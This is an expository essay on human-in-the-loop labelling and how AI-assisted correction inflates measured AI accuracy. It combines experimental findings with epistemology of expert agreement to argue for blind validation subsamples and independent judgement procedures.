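The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did have an answer key. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. They had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. The analysis covered the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, so a participant who accepted everything would have been right 43% of the time. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time on average. Checking therefore helped a great deal, but participants still missed many errors.

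Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections, accepting more of the wrong figures but also rejecting fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The labels were therefore no worse overall. But every missing correction makes the reference set more like the machine's output, even when the correction would have been a mistake. Requiring people to enter the right figure can therefore raise a machine's measured accuracy without making the labels any better.

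The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. Suppose two AI systems each get 100 answers out of 1,000 wrong, one by confusing digits and the other by breaking the definitions. If reviewers catch errors at these rates and leave correct answers alone, the first system will appear 91.8% accurate and the second 96.9%, although both are 90% accurate. If better models mainly eliminate the obvious mistakes, a growing share of the remaining ones will be the kind reviewers miss.

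Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues still warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

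### Whether corrected labels are better than unaided ones

Supporters of the practice can reply that an expert working with a machine produces better labels than one working alone, so a higher score against those labels may be closer to the truth. The experiment by Beck and colleagues can't test this, because everyone in it saw AI answers. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study that gives the argument some support. It came from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, and found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave more consistent and more accurate results.

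People working alone also overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an expert re-examined texts that people had labelled for speaker attributes, concentrating on those where the labels and a language model disagreed. The original labels were rarely wrong, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. For instance, the model had flagged an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed. Because the sample concentrated on disagreements, it probably exaggerates how much people missed overall.

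*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which four annotators labelled the grammar of Czech texts, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. With no other help, they scored 95.0 when correcting and 94.5 from scratch. Across all the conditions, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The reference labels came from comparing all four annotations of each text, two of which had started from the parser's output, and resolving the differences. A parser error would have escaped notice only if the two people working from scratch had made it too. The samples were small, and judging by the reported standard deviations, correcting could have been about a point worse or two points better than working from scratch.

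These results may not conflict with those of Berzak and colleagues. The Czech parser had scored about 91 in earlier tests, while Turbo and RBG scored about 82 on the learners' essays, so the Czech annotators probably had fewer errors to overlook. The comparison in the English study also favoured the human labels, since two people had worked on each sentence in that set and only one on each sentence in the parser-based sets. The English rankings therefore don't show whether a single expert does better alone or with the machine, which a funder that can afford only one expert per proposal needs to know.

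Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested the practice in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. They asked trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology whether cited passages supported sentences in AI-written answers. The assessors' verdicts matched those of the language model GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its verdict. The two conditions used different topics, so some of the increase may come from easier material. Given how often each verdict occurred, the expected matches by chance were 34% and 35%, so differences in verdict frequency don't explain the increase. Another judge then reassessed 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o (chance-corrected agreement of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). This suggests that the assessors were wrong in some of their disagreements with the model, but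 0.27 is low and reflects one person's judgement.

In a less encouraging companion study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used labels to rank 77 sets of search results. If human correction repaired the model's labels, the corrected labels should have produced rankings closer to the fully manual one than the model's labels alone did. The rankings were not detectably closer, though here too the topics differed between conditions.

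A good test of the defence would compare corrected and unaided labels for the same items, produced with the same amount of expert time. Judges who had not seen the machine's output and did not know where each label came from would decide which was better. Checking the labels against a later fact that neither the expert nor the machine could influence, such as a laboratory result, would be better still.

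Even if corrected labels pass that test, they can be a bad standard for judging the machine that helped make them. In the ethics example, the corrected labels were right for 90% of proposals. Suppose experts working blind would be right for only 85%, but their mistakes would be unrelated to the AI's, and they and the AI would never put a proposal in the same wrong category.

| Reference labels | Share correct | Score of the current AI (really 80% accurate) | Score of a perfect AI |
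|---|---|---|---|
| Blind experts | 85% | 68% | 85% |
| Experts correcting the current AI | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The blind labels make both systems look worse than they are, but the perfect one still scores 17 points higher. Against the corrected labels, the two systems tie, because the 100 mistakes the experts missed count in the current system's favour and against the perfect one. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar warning from the search researcher Ian Soboroff that a language model becomes a ceiling on performance when it writes the reference labels. The funder could reasonably use the corrected labels to process its proposals and still refuse to use them to choose its next AI system.

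### Validating with blind and assisted labels

A funder that wants to keep the time savings can set aside part of its data for a proper test.

1. **Draw a blind subsample.** The funder picks proposals at random before experts see any machine labels, and has experts label them unaided. If the match rate is around 80%, 400 proposals give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and 100 give about 8.
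2. **Cross the machine sources.** Other experts correct labels for the same proposals. Chance decides whether each expert starts from system A's labels or system B's, so that every proposal ends up with a blind label, an A-based label and a B-based label.
3. **Judge the differences.** Where these labels conflict, someone who has seen neither system's output ranks them without knowing their sources.
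4. **Report blind and assisted agreement separately.** The funder publishes each system's match rate with the blind labels, with labels corrected from its own output and with labels corrected from the other system's.

The blind labels will contain mistakes too. Dietz (2026) makes this point about manual test sets in general in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judging step helps find these mistakes, but the judge should also check a random sample of proposals where all the labels agree. If she looks only at conflicts between the experts and the machine, her changes can raise their agreement but never lower it, and mistakes they share will stay in the data.

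If separate groups of experts are too expensive, each expert can label a proposal before seeing the machine's label, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt*. The funder should save both versions of the expert's label and test the system against the first. Dietz and colleagues also suggest inserting deliberately wrong labels to see whether reviewers notice them. The funder would have to remove these before using the data.

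Dietz and colleagues show how much the separate figures can differ. They used an AI evaluator to reorder search results and then scored the results with the same evaluator. This is like having reviewers who accept every label. Twelve search systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 against human labels. The reordering also raised scores against the human labels, so part of the gain was real.

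Suppose the funder finds that system A matches 70% of the blind labels, 74% of the labels corrected from system B's output and 88% of those corrected from A's own output. The 14-point difference between the last two figures comes from showing experts A's labels instead of B's. The 70% is the figure to use when comparing A with other systems, and the 88% is how often the funder's experts will leave A's labels unchanged in everyday work.

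## How much an agreed verdict is worth as evidence

When an AI rating and an expert rating match, a funder has to decide how much more to trust the AI rating because the expert agrees. Philosophers have studied the same question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives us no further reason to accept it, even though each follower is just as reliable as the guru.

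His argument compares how likely the second opinion is when the first is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a study needs ethical approval, and the AI system and the expert both answer yes. Let R mean that yes is the right answer. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the funder should multiply its odds on R by this likelihood ratio:

P(machine yes | R)/P(machine yes | not R) × P(expert yes | machine yes, R)/P(expert yes | machine yes, not R)

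The left-hand fraction is the evidence from the machine's answer, and the right-hand fraction is what the expert adds to it. If the right-hand fraction is 1, she adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a **non-discriminating reflector**, someone who is just as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Even if she repeats only 40% of the machine's answers, her agreement adds nothing if that rate is the same for right and wrong answers.

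Say that half of all studies need approval, and that the machine and the expert are each right 80% of the time. The odds on R start at 1 to 1. The machine's yes multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives a probability of 4/5, or 0.80. What the expert's yes adds depends on how she reached it:

| Expert who also answers yes | Chance she agrees if the machine is right | Chance she agrees if it is wrong | Ratio | Probability that yes is right |
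|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Follows blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The expert in the middle row agrees with a right answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and with a wrong answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

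Copying weakens her agreement as evidence, but not her disagreement. She can disagree with the machine only when she has judged for herself, so her disagreement counts as much as that of an expert who never copies. In either case, it brings the probability back down to 0.5.

The funder may not know whether its expert is independent or a blind follower. If it thinks the two are equally likely, her first agreement with the machine also raises the probability that the shared answer is right to 0.86. But a long run of agreement should convince the funder that she is probably a follower, and further matches then add very little evidence. An independent expert would match this machine on 68% of studies, so she would match it ten times in a row only about 2% of the time, whereas a blind follower always would. After ten matches, the odds are about 47 to 1 that she is a follower, and an eleventh match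 raises the probability that the shared answer is right only from 0.800 to 0.802.

### Four kinds of independence

The 0.94 depends on a particular meaning of "independent". Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence and work out which causal conditions guarantee each. In every case they also assume that no opinion causes another.

| Kind of independence | One opinion carries no information about another... | Further causal condition |
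|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | at all | The opinions have no common causes |
| State-conditional | once we know the correct answer | The correct answer is their only common cause |
| Common-cause-conditional | once we know all their common causes | None |
| Problem-conditional | once we know the correct answer and all their common causes | The correct answer does not result jointly from different people's opinions, or from causes that each affect only one person's opinion |

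Competent raters normally fail the unconditional test, because both tend to be right.

The 0.94 depends on state-conditional independence, as does Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Under the theorem, if each voter is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A single shared cue, such as polished prose, can break this independence.

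Common-cause-conditional independence is the easiest to defend, since it follows from the common cause principle. But it can't always support conclusions about how often a group is right, because the correct answer may not be among the common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who learn that a murder suspect bought cyanide. The purchase makes the jurors suspect him and also makes the poisoning possible, but his guilt does not cause their opinions. Problem-conditional independence handles such cases by also holding the correct answer fixed.

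One agent's opinion can carry information about another's even if the two never communicate. Suppose two agents each watch one of two suspects, who will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. We then learn that they didn't meet. If one agent expected a meeting, his suspect probably left home. The other suspect therefore probably stayed in, and the agent watching him probably expected no meeting.

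If the machine's rating influences the expert, none of these guarantees applies. The funder then has to estimate how often the expert agrees with the machine when it is right, and how often she agrees when it is wrong.

### Uninfluenced experts who add little

An expert's agreement with a machine rating may be weak evidence even if the expert never saw the rating. Dietrich and Spiekermann call a problem hard if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong than right. If a team of doctors all rely on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative, they will all be wrong, however carefully each one thinks.

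Suppose five studies in six are easy and one in six has a misleading summary. The machine and the expert, who have no contact, are each right on 95% of the easy studies and 5% of the misleading ones. Each is still right on 80% of studies overall. They are both right on about 75% of studies and both wrong on about 15%, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.83. That probability was higher, at 0.86, when the expert copied half her answers from the machine but no misleading summaries affected them both.

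Hiring more experts would hardly help. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem for this kind of situation, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of easy problems as the number of experts grows. Here that share is five in six, or about 0.83.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives a purer example. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Dawn alone uses a different, equally reliable method based on head movements. If the millions judge a chicken male and Dawn judges it female, the two answers are equally credible. The millions may each have discovered the method alone, but their opinions count as one because anyone who knew one of them could have predicted the rest. Barnett calls one opinion completely dependent on another if, before hearing either, we could be certain that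 the first would accompany the second.

A funder may come close to this if its AI system learned from the same experts' past ratings, or if an expert secretly asks another chatbot.

Barnett also points out that agreement can be stronger evidence than it would be if the raters were independent. Two people with complementary skills rarely make mistakes on the same questions, and if their errors never coincide, every answer they share is right. A funder might therefore gain more by pairing its AI system with an expert who is strong where the system is weak than with the expert who has the best overall record.

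### Influenced experts who add a lot

Goldman describes two ways in which a second opinion can add evidence. The second person may reach the belief by a separate route, as separate eyewitnesses do. Or she may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person never considered, find answers to them, and only then agree. In the second case the first opinion influences hers, but she might have rejected it if it had been false.

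Suppose the AI system highlights the passage its answer is based on. An expert who would be right 80% of the time alone reads the passage, accepts all of the system's right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, and the shared answer is right with probability 0.98. This is higher than the 0.94 for an independent expert, even though she started from the system's answer and it corrected many mistakes she would have made alone.

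In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of those that broke the definitions. Suppose people who caught errors at those rates always accepted correct answers, and were checking a machine that is 80% accurate. The probability that an answer they agreed with was correct would be 0.96 if the machine made only the first kind of error and 0.85 if it made only the second. The same reviewer's approval can therefore be strong evidence against a typing mistake but weak evidence against a conceptual one.

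Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, draws a distinction that applies to these cases. An expert loses her autonomy if she accepts a claim simply because a colleague does, but not if she assesses the colleague's argument for herself. Some dependence can even make a group more reliable. For example, two experts may each know facts that rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, but they have to talk to rule out enough of them to agree on the truth.

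Wright also criticises a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Dellsén treats autonomy as probabilistic independence and assumes that more and less dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. But more dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the conclusion reverses.

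The same applies to the extra agreement produced by showing an expert the machine's answers. If the display raises her agreement with right answers from 80% to 90% and leaves her agreement with wrong ones at 20%, the worth of a match rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95. If it raises only her agreement with wrong answers, from 20% to 30%, the worth falls to 0.91. An analyst who has measured the influence still has to find out how much it raises agreement with right answers and how much with wrong ones.

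### Coady's and Lackey's replies

In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth, arguing that its formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that its examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. He still thinks there is an important truth behind the principle, and he uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it.

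A cascade can start when people judge in turn and see the earlier verdicts. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and the first two answer yes. The third reads the proposal and leans towards no, but the two earlier verdicts outweigh her own opinion, so it is reasonable for her to answer yes. Every later reviewer is in the same position. A hundred matching verdicts may then be no stronger evidence than the first two.

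One influential machine can have the same effect. Suppose the AI system is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%. If the expert leans towards no but sees that the machine answered yes, she should put the odds on yes at 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to 1. It is therefore rational for her to answer yes whatever her own reading suggests, but doing so makes her a non-discriminating reflector, and her recorded agreement adds no evidence to the machine's verdict. The funder could recover the evidence by asking for her own reading before she sees the machine's.

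Goldman's conclusion about non-discriminating reflectors follows directly from the rules of probability. The idea that real followers are non-discriminating is easier to dispute. People often choose whom to follow, and they may pass on plausible rumours more readily than absurd ones. If each person repeats 60% of the true rumours she hears and 50% of the false ones, her repetition has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. But ten people who each make that judgement separately have a combined ratio of about 6, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.86. So additional followers can add evidence if each of them filters what she hears, as Goldman's formula already allows.

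Jennifer Lackey objects more broadly, rejecting the common assumption that several equally qualified people count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Christensen and Lackey (2013) summarise her view in their *Introduction* to a book on disagreement. Barnett explains her argument with an exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad takes from her. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement provides some support if he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable. If he parroted her without thinking, it provides none, but she argues that he was then less rational than Beth, so we can dismiss his opinion without any principle about independence.

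Her distinction is useful, but it doesn't refute Goldman. Suppose Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a right answer. His agreement then has a ratio of 2, so it also counts under Goldman's rule. In Barnett's chicken example, people are equally rational and nobody has parroted anyone, yet the extra opinions still add nothing. We need a principle about dependence to explain why.

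Lackey is right that two opinions don't count as one just because they share a source. In *DESACORDO E DEFERÊNCIA A ESPECIALISTAS*, Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its claim. Each used her own expertise to assess the book, so hearing from both gives a novice more reason to believe the claim than hearing from one. A machine and an expert who read the same proposal can likewise provide separate evidence about it.

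In her other case, Chad judges Beth reliable and then copies her answer. If we didn't already know that he judged her reliable, we learn this from his agreement. But Barnett points out that if we did know, the copied answer adds no evidence. Even if Chad had been ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as well.

If a funder's experts have tested an AI system, approved it and now accept its ratings without further checks, their approval is a reason to trust the system. It might raise the funder's estimate of the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. But the approval is a single piece of evidence about the system, and accepting a thousand ratings unchecked adds no further evidence about the proposals.

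### Whether influence makes experts more accurate

A funder may care more about whether the machine helps its experts reach better verdicts than about what agreement proves. Ratings alone can't show whether it does, because an expert who moves towards the machine's rating could be correcting a mistake or giving up a correct judgement.

Suppose two experts each judge 100 studies with a machine. The machine is right on 80 studies, and so is each expert before seeing its answers. Each expert initially disagrees with the machine on 32 studies. The machine is right on 16 of these and the expert on the other 16.

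| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the machine when it is right | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Switches to the machine when it is wrong | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Final agreement with the machine | 82 | 82 |
| Final number right | 90 | 70 |

Their agreement and their reliance on the machine are identical, but its influence helps Expert A and harms Expert B. If experts keep answers that already match the machine's, the change in accuracy on a yes-or-no question is

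share of cases where only the machine is right × acceptance rate for right advice − share where only the expert is right × acceptance rate for wrong advice

Nobody can work out either part without knowing who was right. Goldman makes the related point that laypeople can assess experts by their track records, because claims that only experts can judge today sometimes become checkable later. For example, people in 2001 could not check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day could.

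For ethical approval, a legal office's later ruling could serve as the check, provided the office has not seen the machine's answer. The overall merit of a proposal is much harder to check. Even if later scientific success were a good measure of merit, the funder would mostly observe success among projects it had funded. It would rarely learn that the machine's answer had led an expert to reject a good project, because that project might never take place.

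### Showing advice or combining separate judgements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements with and without AI advice, and the correct answers were known. The datasets contain 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four of the datasets are medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others include deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

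The study's estimates imply that the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the net gain was about 3 points.

People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and theirs was wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and theirs was right. They were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they mostly kept their own answers and so missed most of the possible gain from the AI's advice.

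Those rates show that advice can make an expert more accurate while making her agreement with the machine weaker evidence. If the expert and machine from the earlier example, each 80% accurate with unrelated errors, followed the same pattern, advice would raise the expert's accuracy from 80% to 82%. But a match between her final answer and the machine's would be right with probability 0.91, down from 0.94.

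Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which one person and the AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, also without AI advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided.

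The separate procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The smallest gains were too slight to matter in practice, and the evidence of a worthwhile gain was weak for beer reviews.

It did better because of how it settled disagreements. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13.

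| Disagreement | Right after seeing AI advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | 80% | 47% |
| Total right, out of 34 | about 17 or 18 | about 21 |

A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, so she sides with a correct AI far more often than the person it contradicted does. She is also more likely than that person to side with the AI when it is wrong. The procedure still produces a net gain in correct verdicts because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

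Tie-breakers did worse than a coin toss when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. This overlap also made agreement weaker evidence. Out of every 100 cases, the AI got 77 right, and people's unaided answers matched it in about 56 of those and about 10 of the 23 it got wrong. A match was therefore right about 85% of the time (56/66), compared with 77% for the AI alone. If the errors had been unrelated, a match would have been right about 88% of the time. Human agreement in these datasets was therefore evidence that the AI was right, but weaker evidence than if the errors had been unrelated.

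In about one case in ten, therefore, the person and the AI made the same mistake, and the procedure accepted the wrong answer without review. A funder that used the procedure should still check a random sample of agreed cases.

The comparison has other limits. No one served as a tie-breaker, and a real one would know that the case was disputed, which might change her judgement. The procedure also uses more human work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. At a disagreement rate of one in three, a funder with 600 proposals would need about 200 extra assessments. Some of the gain may come from that extra judgement rather than from hiding the AI's answer. A fairer test would give the advice method a second person too.

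### When advice may still be better

Advice would improve accuracy more if people were good at recognising when to take it. If the machine and the experts are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the separate procedure is right 89.6% of the time. To match that, an expert who sees advice would have to accept right advice 60 percentage points more often than wrong advice. In the ten datasets, people accepted right advice 14 points more often.

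Explanations did not consistently widen it. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions in which the AI also explained its answers. The separate procedure was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these versions, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

All three defeats came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone told real reviews from fake ones correctly only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. A tie-breaker who is almost guessing will often reject the AI's correct answers. With those accuracies and unrelated errors, the separate procedure would be right about 69% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers could do equally well by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with it, and much better by always accepting its answers.

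The quality of the tie-breaker matters in less extreme cases too. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted the people into thirds by their accuracy without advice. The separate procedure beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate. But when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, people in every third did worse with the separate procedure than with advice. An organisation with one good expert and several weak ones should therefore save the good one for disputed cases, or show her the advice if no competent second judge is available.

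Much also depends on which mistakes do the most harm. When the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice. If the AI's errors are rare but disastrous, a person who has already reached the right answer and sticks to it may matter more than a higher average score.

If the machine is clearly more accurate than the expert, there is a case for telling her to accept its answer every time. The philosopher Joseph Raz made this argument about human authorities, as Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Someone who gives an authority extra weight but sometimes overrules it still makes mistakes at her own higher rate whenever she overrules it. She can match the authority's accuracy only by always deferring. Lackey replies that she could do better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong.

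Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time. An expert who always accepts its answers is also right 90% of the time, but the funder is then paying her to repeat them. If she corrects a quarter of its errors and never overrules a right answer, she is right 92.5% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the machine improves her accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Lackey's policy therefore depends on experts whose certainty is well founded, and the funder can check that only by recording the overruled cases and finding out later who was right.
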